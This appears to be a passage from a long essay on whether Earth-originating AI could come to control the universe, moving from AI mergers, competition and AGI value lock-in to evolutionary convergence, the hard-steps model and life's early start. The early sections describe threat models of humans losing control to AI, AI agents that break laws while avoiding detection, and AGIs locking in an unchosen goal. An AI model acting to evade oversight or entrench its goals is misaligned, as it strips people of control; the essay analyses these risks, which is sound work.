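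All these schemes require each side to check what the shared system will do, which is difficult even with ordinary software. In 2015, the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write an innocent-looking program for verifying that objects were nuclear weapons, with a hidden flaw that would let a country cheat. The winning program accepted an object containing very little nuclear material. Yudkowsky expects very intelligent AIs to overcome such problems and act together as one agent. Assadi is less sure, because if future systems resemble today's neural networks, their own code may be about as opaque to them as our brains are to us. The merger route therefore depends on progress in reading and verifying neural networks, and it is too early to say how far that will go.

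### Competition that nobody controls

Perhaps nobody wins and nobody reaches an agreement. Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers, for example, were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases, but the same land could feed more of them. They tended to win fights over territory, and after thousands of years almost everyone was a farmer, though no one had been able to decide whether this should happen.

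Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and defences so good that a group can ignore its competitors. If competition wins whenever all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where each of the last two probabilities assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. Someone who puts each at 50% must accept at least a one in eight chance of an evolutionary future. To bring this minimum below 1%, they could put each at 20%. But that means believing that each safeguard has an 80% chance of appearing even when those before it have failed, and nobody has strong evidence for such confidence.

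Competition may not always win, even without these safeguards. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, apparently at some cost to their economies, and they have not disappeared. Assadi replies that inefficiency may be unusually easy to survive in the modern world, because most rich countries live far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for selection to eliminate slightly inefficient practices. Neither condition is likely to last forever, because resources are finite and there may be only so much technology to discover.

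AI could make the pressure stronger. A company that reviews every decision its AI system makes will be slower than one that reviews none, so each company has a reason to hand over more decisions when its rivals do. An AI agent that avoids breaking the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught. If the less scrupulous agent makes more money, other companies will copy it. People could lose control this way even if nobody intended to give it up and no AI system planned to take it. The absence of a singleton therefore does not protect people from an AI takeover.

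Selection favours whatever gets copied, and people still decide which AI systems to copy, so it need not favour ruthless ones. Dogs have been under intense selection for thousands of years and are much friendlier to humans than wolves are, because breeders chose the friendly ones. The danger grows as AI systems take over the choosing, or as competition puts people who choose carefully at a disadvantage.

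### Keeping control of one planet

Past rulers have lost control because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, or somebody overthrew them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do almost all human work, could remove these causes of change. They call a feature of society, such as its political system or the values of whoever is in power, *locked in* from a certain time if its long-run fate was uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

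Forethought explains how a dominant power could use their method to make a constitution last:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It builds its army and police from AI systems and robots that obey the constitution. These also stop anyone from building armed systems that do not.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's *weights*, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in many places.
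4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original from storage to check that they still have the same goals.

New citizens might pose no threat either, because a government that could design their minds could give them values that supported the regime. It would then have little need to watch them.

The third step makes ordinary decay a minor problem. Suppose each stored copy has a one in a million chance of corruption every year. A single copy would last about a million years on average. With three copies, the ruler can compare them every year and repair any one that disagrees with the other two, so it loses the original only if two fail in the same year. The chance of this is about three in a trillion per year, or 0.3% over a billion years. With five copies, three would have to fail in the same year, and the chance over a billion years falls to one in a hundred million. These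 figures assume that the copies fail independently, but a saboteur or a shared design flaw could corrupt all of them at once.

Comparing later systems with the original AGI can reveal only whether they have changed. If the ruler's training gave the original a slightly mistaken goal, these protections would preserve the mistake. That should worry a ruler who wants a particular future, but it is not a reason to think that lock-in won't happen. An AI could lock in a goal that no human ever chose.

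Interpretation is another difficulty. Forethought compares the reloaded AGI to the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, called up to explain what the US Constitution means. But in 1791, four years after helping to draft it, the two men disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. An AGI reloaded after a million years would have to learn a great deal about the world before it could apply its constitution, and what it learned might affect its answer, though there is less room for this with simple goals than with complicated ones.

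History seems to count against any regime lasting so long. Assadi notes that even a world government that survived for a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can support life. Forethought replies that past instability need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before it settles into a slot. This reply is reasonable for instability caused by old age and succession, since software has neither problem. Rebellion and unexpected inventions are harder to rule out. A ruler could probably prevent them only after discovering nearly every important technology, and it would have to survive until then.

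Lock-in can happen without a singleton. If defence is much easier than attack, several countries could each make their own system permanent without any of them controlling the others.

### Keeping control across space

An agent ruling a galaxy would face much longer communication delays than any ruler on Earth has faced. A radio message takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, so one government could run both planets if it left urgent decisions to local officials. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and the reply takes another 100,000. The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so a government here would learn of a rebellion there 2.5 million years after it began. Any ships it sent would take at least another 2.5 million years to arrive.

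Agents with identical goals may not need a central authority, which could not give useful orders over such distances. Copies of a paperclip maximiser, for example, can each start work on the nearest star without consulting the rest. Some goals need more planning. If the goal is to build exactly a thousand monuments, the copies can avoid building a thousand each by dividing up the sky before they leave.

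Goals that need interpretation are harder for copies of an agent to keep sharing. Copies told to do what a wise humanity would want might study the question for a million years in different galaxies and reach different conclusions, and they could not consult each other in time to prevent this. Each copy would also have to act without knowing whether its distant neighbours still shared its goals. An agent with a narrow goal is therefore more likely to remain one agent across a galaxy than an agent with complex values that it is still working out.

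Failures also become more likely as the number of settlements grows. If each settlement had a one in a hundred million chance of failing over a billion years, a single planet would be very safe, but a galaxy with settlements around 100 billion stars would have about 1,000 failures. Loyal neighbours might contain a failed settlement in the interior, but one at the frontier could spread to unclaimed stars.

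Suppose the stars are 10 light years apart and ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so each journey takes 100 years. The loyal colonists spend 900 years at each star building things they value before sending out the next ships, so they take 10 million years to cross the galaxy. A deviant group that waits only 100 years at each star crosses it in 2 million years and would claim most of the stars ahead, even though it began as one mistake. Hanson argued in 1998 that this kind of selection could favour colonists who use everything they have to spread. According to Assadi, agents whose main goal is to copy themselves could eventually dominate the universe.

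The loyal colonists could counter this by also leaving after 100 years and putting off building until nobody was left to race. Assadi credits Shulman with an early version of this argument, which applies to any agent that cares about the distant future and is willing to wait. If all the colonists behave this way, the race removes the impatient ones and has little effect on what the rest value. A singleton could also send most of its ships directly from home. This would take more energy at the start, but errors would have fewer generations of settlers in which to build up, leaving less for selection to act on.

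The expansion of the universe will eventually separate settlements in different groups of galaxies for good. In coordinates that expand with space, the radius of the reachable universe halves roughly every 12 billion years under the standard cosmological model. Groups of galaxies that are now a billion light years apart will lose contact after about 50 billion years, and groups 10 million light years apart after about 130 billion. Gravity will keep the Milky Way and Andromeda together. Once groups have lost contact, none can attack another or interfere with its values.

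No agent from Earth can control the whole universe, because most of it is out of reach. Even the reachable part is too large to supervise. Light leaving Earth today can only ever reach places that are now within 16.5 billion light years, and a signal can get a reply only from places within half that distance, 8.25 billion light years. Halving the radius divides the volume by eight, so in about seven eighths of the reachable universe, settlers could arrive but never report home.

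An agent trying to control the reachable universe would have to build that control into its ships before they left. It would need goals that its copies could pursue without consulting one another, and a way to stop copies that deviated from those goals and spread faster from taking over the frontier. There would also have to be no established civilisation in its path. Most urgently, the agent would have to control every launch site before a rival used one, because a ship that left a day after the rival's, at the same near-light speed, would never catch up.

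## Whether evolution tends to produce technological intelligence

An optimiser leaving Earth would encounter established civilisations only if other planets produce them. How often they do depends on *q*, the chance that a habitable planet yields a technological civilisation. Earth is the only planet known to have done so, but many of its lineages have evolved separately for hundreds of millions of years. Biologists have used these lineages to ask whether evolution tends towards intelligence or reached it by accident.

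### Replaying the history of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He thought each replay would turn out differently, because small accidents would change everything that followed. Biologists call this dependence on chance events *contingency*. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* quotes the passage in which Gould doubted that even a million replays would produce anything like *Homo sapiens* again.

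Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, replied that separate lineages often reach the same outcome, which biologists call *convergence*. As Blount (2017) explains in *Replaying Evolution*, Conway Morris takes this as a sign that evolution has few possible outcomes, though it can reach them in many ways. He thinks that if evolution were replayed, the details would differ, but some animal would probably become intelligent.

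The table shows how often five traits have evolved on Earth.

| Trait | Lineages that evolved it separately |
|---|---|
| Eyes | many |
| Powered flight | insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats |
| Large brains | several, including primates, dolphins, some birds and octopuses |
| Tool use | several, including apes, crows and octopuses |
| Cumulative culture that leads to technology | humans |

In cumulative culture, each generation adds to what earlier ones learned, so people use tools that none of them could have invented alone. Conway Morris's view predicts that most replays would include all five traits. Gould's view is compatible with some of them recurring, especially eyes, which are useful even in their simplest form. But it gives no reason to expect a single lineage to combine large brains, tool use and cumulative culture, all of which a species needs to build a radio telescope.

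How unique humans look also depends on how we describe them. Why Evolution Is True's *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011) compares human intelligence to feathers and elephants' trunks, each of which evolved only once. Yet flight evolved four times, three of them without feathers. The astronomer Carl Sagan made a similar point about intelligence. He was looking for any creature that could build and operate a radio telescope, and he thought there might be many routes to one, each unlikely, so that their chances would add up. Since *q* also does not depend on a civilisation's biology, it could be large even if nothing resembling a human ever evolved again.

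### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists can replay the history of bacteria, though not of animals. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks of broth containing a little glucose. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold in six to seven generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample that they can later revive.

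By 2017, the experiment's 12 *E. coli* populations had passed 66,500 generations. They have changed in much the same ways, with larger cells, faster growth on glucose and similar fitness. But the broth also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. In January 2003, after about 33,000 generations, one flask turned cloudy because its bacteria had begun to feed on the citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that none of the other 11 populations had gained this ability after 30 years.

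Yong (2008) points out in *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* that each population had probably tried every ordinary mutation several times. This population might have had an extremely rare mutation, or earlier mutations might have made the ability easier to evolve. Blount, who was then Lenski's student, tested the two explanations by reviving frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If the ability depended only on a rare mutation, it should have been equally likely to evolve from any starting point.

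In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) tested more than 40 trillion bacterial cells, and citrate use evolved again 17 times. All 17 cases began with bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. None came from the 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor or the 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. If every cell had had the same chance of evolving citrate use, we would expect about seven of the 17 cases to come from those early cells. The chance that none would is less than one in a thousand.

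Later genetic studies showed how this happened. Early in the experiment, some bacteria evolved to eat glucose faster, but leaked acetate. Some of their descendants adapted to eating the acetate, and one of these adaptations happened to prepare their metabolism for citrate. Then a copying error put a gene for importing citrate under the control of a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Without the earlier adaptation, the imported citrate would have harmed the cells. Once the bacteria could use a little citrate, natural selection steadily improved the ability.

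Something similar happened in nature between about 440 and 420 million years ago, when five mutations changed a protein in the ancestors of bony vertebrates so that it responded only to the hormone cortisol. When Joseph Thornton's research group put those five mutations into a reconstruction of the older protein, the protein stopped responding to any hormone. The change was possible only because the protein had also acquired other mutations, which by themselves had no effect on its sensitivity to hormones.

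Anole lizards show the opposite pattern. On each large Caribbean island, some anoles live on the ground and have long legs, while others live on twigs and have short ones. In 1998, Jonathan Losos and his colleagues found that a twig anole's closest relatives are usually other kinds of anole on the same island, so the same types must have evolved repeatedly. Their ancestors already had legs, and small changes in leg length were useful immediately. Citrate use, by contrast, required several mutations that didn't help with eating citrate until all were in place. Growing a larger brain seems more like lengthening a leg. Language and cumulative culture may be more like eating citrate, but nobody knows how many separate changes they required.

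The citrate result does not show that the ability is rare everywhere. Blount notes that other researchers have obtained citrate users by subjecting *E. coli* to long and intense selection. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) argues that the lack of further cases in Lenski's flasks only gives the impression that the ability depended on a particular history.

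An outcome can also be contingent in any one population but almost certain to occur somewhere on a planet. If each population had a one in twelve chance of evolving citrate use, the chance that at least one in a hundred populations would evolve it is 1 − (11/12)¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. Gould could therefore be right that our lineage was very lucky, even if some lineage was bound to become intelligent. The value of *q* depends on how many lineages had a chance and how small that chance was.

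### Innovations that seem to have happened once

In *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (2006), the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij examined 23 innovations that biologists usually consider unique, including sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language. He compared them with 55 that evolved more than once, such as eyes, ears and the injection of venom. According to Live Science, most of the unique innovations (human language is the exception) are more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones are much more recent.

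According to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, Vermeij thinks a loss of evidence explains this much better than a greater role for luck in the early history of life. The further back we look, the more likely it is that an innovation happened several times and all but one of the lineages disappeared without trace.

For example, suppose an innovation happened five times, and each lineage had a 20% chance of leaving evidence that we would recognise. The chance that at least one of them leaves evidence is 67%, and the chance that exactly one does is 41%. So if we know about the innovation at all, there is a 61% chance that it looks unique.

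Vermeij concludes that much of evolution is repeatable. UC Davis' *Life, the Remake* lists photosynthesis, seeds, mineralised bones and even human language among the innovations he would expect to appear again. His argument is weakest for language, which evolved too recently for its uniqueness to be explained by hundreds of millions of years of lost evidence. An extinct species might have had a language without leaving any sign of it, but among living species only humans have one. Vermeij's 78 cases also can't be used to estimate how probable a typical innovation is, because they include only innovations that evolved on Earth and that biologists found interesting enough to discuss.

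### Separate brains

Some birds are about as clever as apes. Ravens plan ahead, and crows use tools and can count. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün compares a bird with a 10-gram brain to a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor, a lizard-like animal, about 320 million years ago, and biologists disagreed for decades about whether both groups had inherited their intelligence from it.

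In mammals, the circuits used for reasoning lie in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet on the outside of the brain. Birds have no such sheet, but in the 1960s Harvey Karten found similar circuits in a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge, and concluded that both groups had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two regions grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

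Three papers published in *Science* in February 2025 compared the brains in more detail. In one, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025) tracked when and where neurons formed in the embryos of chicks, mice and geckos, and identified cell types by their active genes. The finished circuits were alike, but they had formed at different times and in different regions of the brain. Another team, including Bastienne Zaremba, made an atlas of the cells in the chick's brain and found that birds and mammals build similar circuits from different types of neuron.

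These results are good evidence that the circuits evolved separately, though from some shared starting material. Neurons that silence other neurons are much the same in both groups. In the third paper, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and others found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these brain regions develop. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied circuits that process the senses, and chicks and mice are not known for their reasoning, so their results don't directly show that intelligence evolved separately. It is still reasonable to infer that it did in crows and apes, because their common ancestor probably had little intelligence.

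Octopuses are a much more distant case, because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, which *Embryonic development of a centralised brain in coleoid cephalopods* compares to the number in a ferret's brain. Octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jars and carry shells as shields. But *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* describes octopuses and their relatives as largely solitary, short-lived animals that breed only once. A young octopus therefore has little chance to learn from an older one, and its own discoveries are usually lost when it dies.

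Flexible problem-solving seems to have evolved at least three times, in animals that live very differently, so it is plausible that clever animals would appear on other planets with complex animal life. But only one of these lineages has produced a civilisation, and dolphins, crows and octopuses show no sign of developing one.

### The case against convergence

The best-known argument that human-like intelligence is a one-off comes from the astronomer Charles Lineweaver. His *Paleontological Tests* (2007) responds to Sagan and to Frank Drake, who carried out the first radio search for other civilisations. Both had cited fossils that seem to show a trend towards larger brains over the past 200 million years.

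Lineweaver thinks the trend towards larger brains appears because people chose to measure a trait that is unusual in humans. Our brains are unusually large for our body size, so brain size must have grown somewhere along the line that led to us. Nose length would show a similar trend along the line that led to elephants, but that wouldn't mean evolution tends to produce trunks. On the graph of brain size, most lineages stayed roughly flat after they split from ours, although those leading to birds, dolphins, and hoofed and carnivorous mammals rose.

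A large brain isn't enough for technology either. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without developing technology, and an animal that lives underwater and has no hands may never be able to. This objection seems right to me, so the repeated evolution of large brains is only weak evidence for a high *q*.

Lineweaver's other main argument treats isolated continents as independent experiments in the evolution of land vertebrates. The Conversation's *What biological clocks and geological rocks tell us about life in space* explains that these experiments began when the supercontinent Pangaea started to break up about 180 million years ago. If there is an "intelligence niche" that animals tend to fill, we might expect one species to have filled it in Australia and another in South America. Instead, the only species to do so evolved in Africa and spread from there.

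The best reply is that the trials were too few and too short to rule out much. Humans spread to every continent except Antarctica within about 100,000 years of leaving Africa, which ended the other trials almost as soon as one had succeeded. The absence of a second civilisation is therefore evidence only that no other continent produced one first. The table is based on the assumptions that four other continents were each isolated for 50 million years, or 200 million in total, and that intelligence had the same chance of appearing in any year.

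| Average wait on one continent | Chance that none of the four succeeds | Chance that one continent would succeed within a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million years | 2% | nearly 100% |
| 200 million years | 37% | 99% |
| 1 billion years | 82% | 63% |
| 10 billion years | 98% | 10% |

Technological intelligence did not evolve on the other continents, which is strong evidence that it does not usually appear within 50 million years. But this result would be unsurprising whether the average wait was one billion years or ten billion, and that difference matters a lot for *q*. The continents were also not fully independent trials, since all their land vertebrates started with similar bodies and brains.

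Lineweaver also argues that if no other species on Earth evolved technological intelligence, aliens are even less likely to have done so, because our closest relatives are here and aliens would share none of our ancestry. But distant relatives can share a trait that closer ones lack. Birds and bats can both fly, for example, but crocodiles, the closest living relatives of birds, cannot. There are also far more planets than continents, so something that happened once on Earth may have happened on many other planets. Lineweaver supports the search for other civilisations, partly because he thinks he may have misread the evidence.

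### Why a single occurrence need not mean improbability

Eukaryotic cells, the complex cells that make up animals, plants and fungi, seem to have arisen only once in about four billion years. But the shared ancestry of all living eukaryotes shows only that one lineage has surviving descendants. Others may have died out, as Vermeij's argument suggests, so the apparent single origin doesn't establish that the step was extremely improbable.

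An ability may have evolved only once or twice because the first lineages to acquire it prevented others from doing so. The ability to live on light evolved twice, early in the history of life and by completely different chemical routes, so it may not be very difficult to evolve. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* proposes that it has not evolved again because the two successful groups took up the available opportunities, leaving any newcomer to compete against organisms already good at using light. The paper suggests that eukaryotic cells, and even life, may look improbable for the same reason.

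If the first success always prevents later ones, we can infer almost nothing about how difficult a step is from the number of times it occurred. Eukaryotic cells might take ten million years to appear on average on one planet, and ten billion on another. Anyone who evolves on either planet will find exactly one origin in their past, because they could not exist without one and the first prevented a second.

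But the first lineage to evolve a trait does not always prevent others from evolving it. Insects flew long before pterosaurs, birds and bats, yet all three still evolved flight. The case for exclusion is strongest for technological intelligence, because humans occupied almost the whole planet very quickly. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) raises the possibility that humans even prevented a closely related species with similar intelligence from surviving alongside them. The case is weaker for eukaryotic cells, since bacteria still thrive almost everywhere and some of them might have had room to evolve in the same direction. Lineweaver accepts that the first animals with heads may have kept other lineages from evolving heads, but says this would be difficult to establish.

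The rarity of language is harder to explain by exclusion alone. A species with language could have stopped others from developing it, but the animals that lived before humans faced no such competitor. They had hundreds of millions of years to evolve language, and as far as we know none did. That is some evidence that the step is difficult, although large enough brains and complex enough social lives may also have had to evolve first.

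### The steps before animals

Crows and octopuses are independent tests of whether evolution tends to produce intelligence only from the point where their lineages split. Lineweaver estimates that animals which evolved eyes independently had evolved separately for about 500 million of their four billion years, or 12%. Before that, they had the same ancestors, from which they inherited the same genetic code, the same kind of complex cell and much of the machinery for building a body. Even brains that differ greatly in structure are made of neurons.

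This shared inheritance may also make convergence more likely. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) describes a survey of animals, plants and yeasts in which similar traits had often evolved through separate mutations in the same genes. Life on another planet would not have those genes. If octopuses and crows became clever partly because both started with neurons, they do not show that life without neurons would become clever too.

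All these animals also evolved on the same planet. If Earth has had an unusually stable climate or an unusual amount of oxygen, every lineage has benefited, so we cannot detect that luck by comparing them.

We can therefore split *q* into two parts:

*q* = P(complex animals) × P(technological civilisation, given complex animals).

The first part covers everything from the chemistry that started life to the first animals with nervous systems. Convergence among animals is evidence only about the second part, because crows, dolphins and octopuses on Earth would be just as clever however rarely other planets produced complex animals. If half of all planets with complex animals eventually produce a civilisation, *q* is 0.05 if one habitable planet in ten gets as far as complex animals, but 5 × 10⁻²¹ if only one in 10²⁰ does, and we would then probably be alone in the reachable universe.

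## What the timing of evolution on Earth says about rarity

The fossil record gives rough dates for the main events between the first life and the first radio telescopes. These dates are relevant to both parts of *q*, and some researchers infer from them that technological civilisations must be extremely rare. The inference doesn't require knowing how life began or how brains evolve.

### Carter's argument

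The physicist Brandon Carter published the argument in 1983 and updated it in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007). It concerns observers, meaning beings able to wonder how common they are, and runs as follows:

1. Observers appeared late in the period during which Earth can support them.
2. The time evolution needs to produce observers depends on biology, while the length of the habitable period depends mainly on the star. Nothing makes the two times similar.
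3. The time evolution needs on average is therefore probably either much shorter than the habitable period or much longer.
4. If it were much shorter, observers would have appeared early.
5. It is therefore probably much longer, and most suitable planets never produce observers.

Our existence is compatible with this conclusion. If evolution usually needs far longer to produce observers than a planet stays habitable, observers arise only on the few planets where it went unusually fast. Most of those observers would appear late in their planet's habitable period, as we did.

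In 1983, Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, about 10 billion years, so humans seemed to have appeared about halfway through. Later climate models put us nearer the end. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) explains that as the Sun brightens, rocks weather faster and draw carbon dioxide out of the air, until plants no longer have enough to live on. Many estimates give complex life about another billion years. Earth has had oceans for about 4.4 billion years, so roughly 80% of its habitable period has passed.

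The third point is the weakest, because it depends on what we believed beforehand. Suppose someone thinks the average time could be anything from a million years to 10¹⁹ years, with equal probability for each factor of ten. They would give only a 5% chance that it lies within a factor of two of Earth's habitable period. If they were already confident that it lay between one billion and 100 billion years, the chance would be 30%, and the match would hardly need explaining.

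The fourth point is much safer. If observers arose through a single random event with an average wait of 500 million years, the chance of waiting more than 4.4 billion years would be about one in 6,600. We can't rule out very long average waits in the same way, because of the observation selection effect.

### The hard-steps model

Carter also proposed a simple model of how evolution could take so long. In the model, observers appear only after a series of steps, some of which are hard. A step is hard if it takes much longer on average than the planet stays habitable, so its difficulty depends on the time available. In Carter's example, rolling two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws of a die but hard with only a dozen, which give about a 24% chance.

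The model assumes that a hard step has the same small chance of happening in every year. If its average waiting time is τ, the chance that it happens within a much shorter time *t* is about *t*/τ. For *n* steps, we multiply these chances together. But the steps must also happen in the right order, because animals can't evolve before cells. There are *n*! possible orders (*n*! is 1 × 2 × ... × *n*) and only one is right, so

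P(all *n* steps by time *t*) ≈ *t*ⁿ / (*n*! × τ₁ × τ₂ × ... × τₙ).

For example, take three steps with average waits of 50, 100 and 500 billion years, on a planet with 5 billion years available:

5³ / (6 × 50 × 100 × 500) = 125 / 15,000,000 ≈ 0.0000083.

About eight planets in a million would finish. The formula slightly overstates the chance, but an exact calculation also gives about eight in a million.

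The chance of completing *n* hard steps grows with the *n*th power of the available time, so most successes come late. With three hard steps, halving the time divides the chance by eight, so of the planets that complete all three within 5 billion years, only one in eight does so in the first 2.5 billion.

The model also makes a surprising prediction about the steps themselves. On planets that finish within a window of length *T*, a hard step is about equally likely to have happened in any year of the window. This is true whether its average wait is 50 billion years or 500 billion. The dates of the steps are therefore like *n* points scattered at random along a line, which on average divide the line into *n* + 1 equal parts:

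average gap = *T* / (*n* + 1).

The table applies this to the three-step example.

| Step | Average wait with unlimited time | Average date on planets that finish within 5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 billion years | 1.25 billion years |
| 2 | 100 billion years | 2.5 billion years |
| 3 | 500 billion years | 3.75 billion years |

The third step is ten times harder than the first, but on successful planets it takes no longer. So if a step was hard, we can't infer how hard from the time it took on Earth.

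The last gap, between the appearance of observers and the end of the window, has the same average length as the others. We can use this to estimate how many hard steps there were, by dividing the time that has passed by the time left:

*n* ≈ time passed / time left.

If Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years and will remain so for another 5 billion, which is close to what Carter assumed in 1983, the estimated number of hard steps is about one. If 0.9 billion years remain, the estimate is about five. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, cites a newer estimate that the biosphere could last another 1.8 billion years, which would suggest two or three steps. The timing of random events varies widely, so none of these estimates is precise. They also assume that there were hard steps, so they can't show that there were any.

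Hanson argued in 1998 that major events in the history of life are spaced roughly evenly, as the model predicts. The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright, the gaps between these five events average 840 million years, close to the time Earth probably has left. The longest gap is only two or three times the shortest.

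This regularity is weaker evidence than it looks. Random points are usually spaced less evenly, but the longest of four random gaps would still be within three times the shortest about one time in ten. The people who draw up such lists also know what spacing the model predicts, and they have many events to choose from, such as the evolution of sex, which is on Carter's own list of six.

### Estimating the waiting times

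Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, instead chose the steps and estimated how long each takes on average. Their main example has four transitions, with a window that opens 4.2 billion years ago and lasts 5.2 billion years:

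- the origin of life, 3.8 billion years ago
- complex cells, 1.8 billion years ago
- sexual reproduction, 1.2 billion years ago
- human intelligence, roughly now

They started from a prior in which each average waiting time was almost completely unknown. It could be as short as the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide or as long as 10¹⁹ years, with every factor of ten in between equally probable. They then calculated how probable Earth's dates would be for each combination of waiting times, given that all the transitions happened before the window closed.

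Earth's dates are stronger evidence against short average waits than against long ones. If a transition took a billion years on Earth, its average wait is very unlikely to be only 100 million years. But an average wait of a million billion years fits Earth's dates about as well as one of a thousand billion, because observers would see similar dates either way. The table shows the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a given chance of completing every transition. The three-transition model leaves out the evolution of sexual reproduction.

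| | Better than 1 in 100 | Better than 1 in 10¹² | Better than 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three transitions, prior | 27% | 51% | 84% |
| Three transitions, after using the dates | 0.2% | 6% | 30% |
| Four transitions, prior | 18% | 39% | 71% |
| Four transitions, after using the dates | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the average waits for the evolutionary transitions that led to intelligent life probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They also conclude that we may be the only civilisation in the observable universe, but this holds only if intelligent life elsewhere has to go through similar transitions.

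Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' conclusion depends heavily on the longest average wait the prior allows. They defend a high limit on the grounds that the number of possible combinations grows quickly. If a transition required one particular combination of 60 features, each present or absent, that combination would be one of about 10¹⁸ possibilities. In the three-transition model, we could give even odds to a planet having more than a 10% chance of success only if we were sure beforehand that no average wait exceeded about 6 billion years. They consider such confidence unreasonable.

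I agree that nobody knows enough to be that confident. But the dates are evidence only against short waits, and the astronomically long ones come from the prior. If a biologist had good reason to think that complex cells take 20 billion years on average, rather than 10¹⁵ years, the dates would give them no reason to change their mind. The calculation also treats our own existence as no evidence about how common observers are. The self-indication assumption treats it as evidence that observers are common, which makes the very long waits improbable.

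### Whether life started easily

Life seems to have appeared soon after Earth could support it, and many scientists have taken this as a sign that life starts easily. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, reports that earlier researchers used the early start to put the probability of life arising above 13%, with 95% confidence. Brewer considers the evidence far from conclusive because it doesn't rule out that life has begun only once in the history of the universe.

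The difficulty is that if intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, life must start early on any planet that has observers. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, measured how much this weakens the evidence. They compared how quickly life appeared with how late it could have appeared and still left time for us:

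likelihood ratio ≈ latest useful start / actual start,

with both times counted from when Earth became habitable. On optimistic assumptions, life appeared within 200 million years and could have waited 3 billion, which favours easy life by 15 to 1. On conservative ones, it took up to 800 million years and had only 900 million available, so the ratio is 1.1 and the early start tells us almost nothing. Spiegel and Turner concluded that the answer depended mostly on the prior.

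They had to assume how long intelligence takes to evolve. In 2020, the astronomer David Kipping treated this as unknown too and compared two hypotheses about life. If life is "fast", its average wait is far shorter than the time it took to leave its first trace on Earth, and if it is "slow", the wait is far longer. He found that the evidence favours fast life by at least

*T* / (2*t*),

where *T* is the length of the habitable window and *t* is the time before the first trace. The formula makes sense in terms of random points. If life and intelligence are both hard, their dates are two random points in the window, and the chance that the earlier one falls within a short time *t* of the start is about 2*t*/*T*. If life is fast, an early start is almost certain. The table gives the odds from Kipping's two papers, which assume a window of 5.3 billion years.

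| Evidence of early life | Age in billions of years | Odds in favour of fast life |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopic fossils from Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered mats built by microbes, from Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon inside a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Genetic estimate for the last ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

Kipping's 2025 paper is based on the last row, where the odds of 13 to 1 exceed the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for "strong evidence". He shows that the odds stay at 10 to 1 or above even if the biosphere lasts much longer than expected, or if an unknown civilisation lived on Earth as early as 535 million years ago. But he warns that the genetic date is new and may not survive scrutiny. According to *Beyond the Drake Equation* (2023), the oldest generally accepted evidence of life is 3.48 billion years old, which would make the odds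 about 3 to 1.

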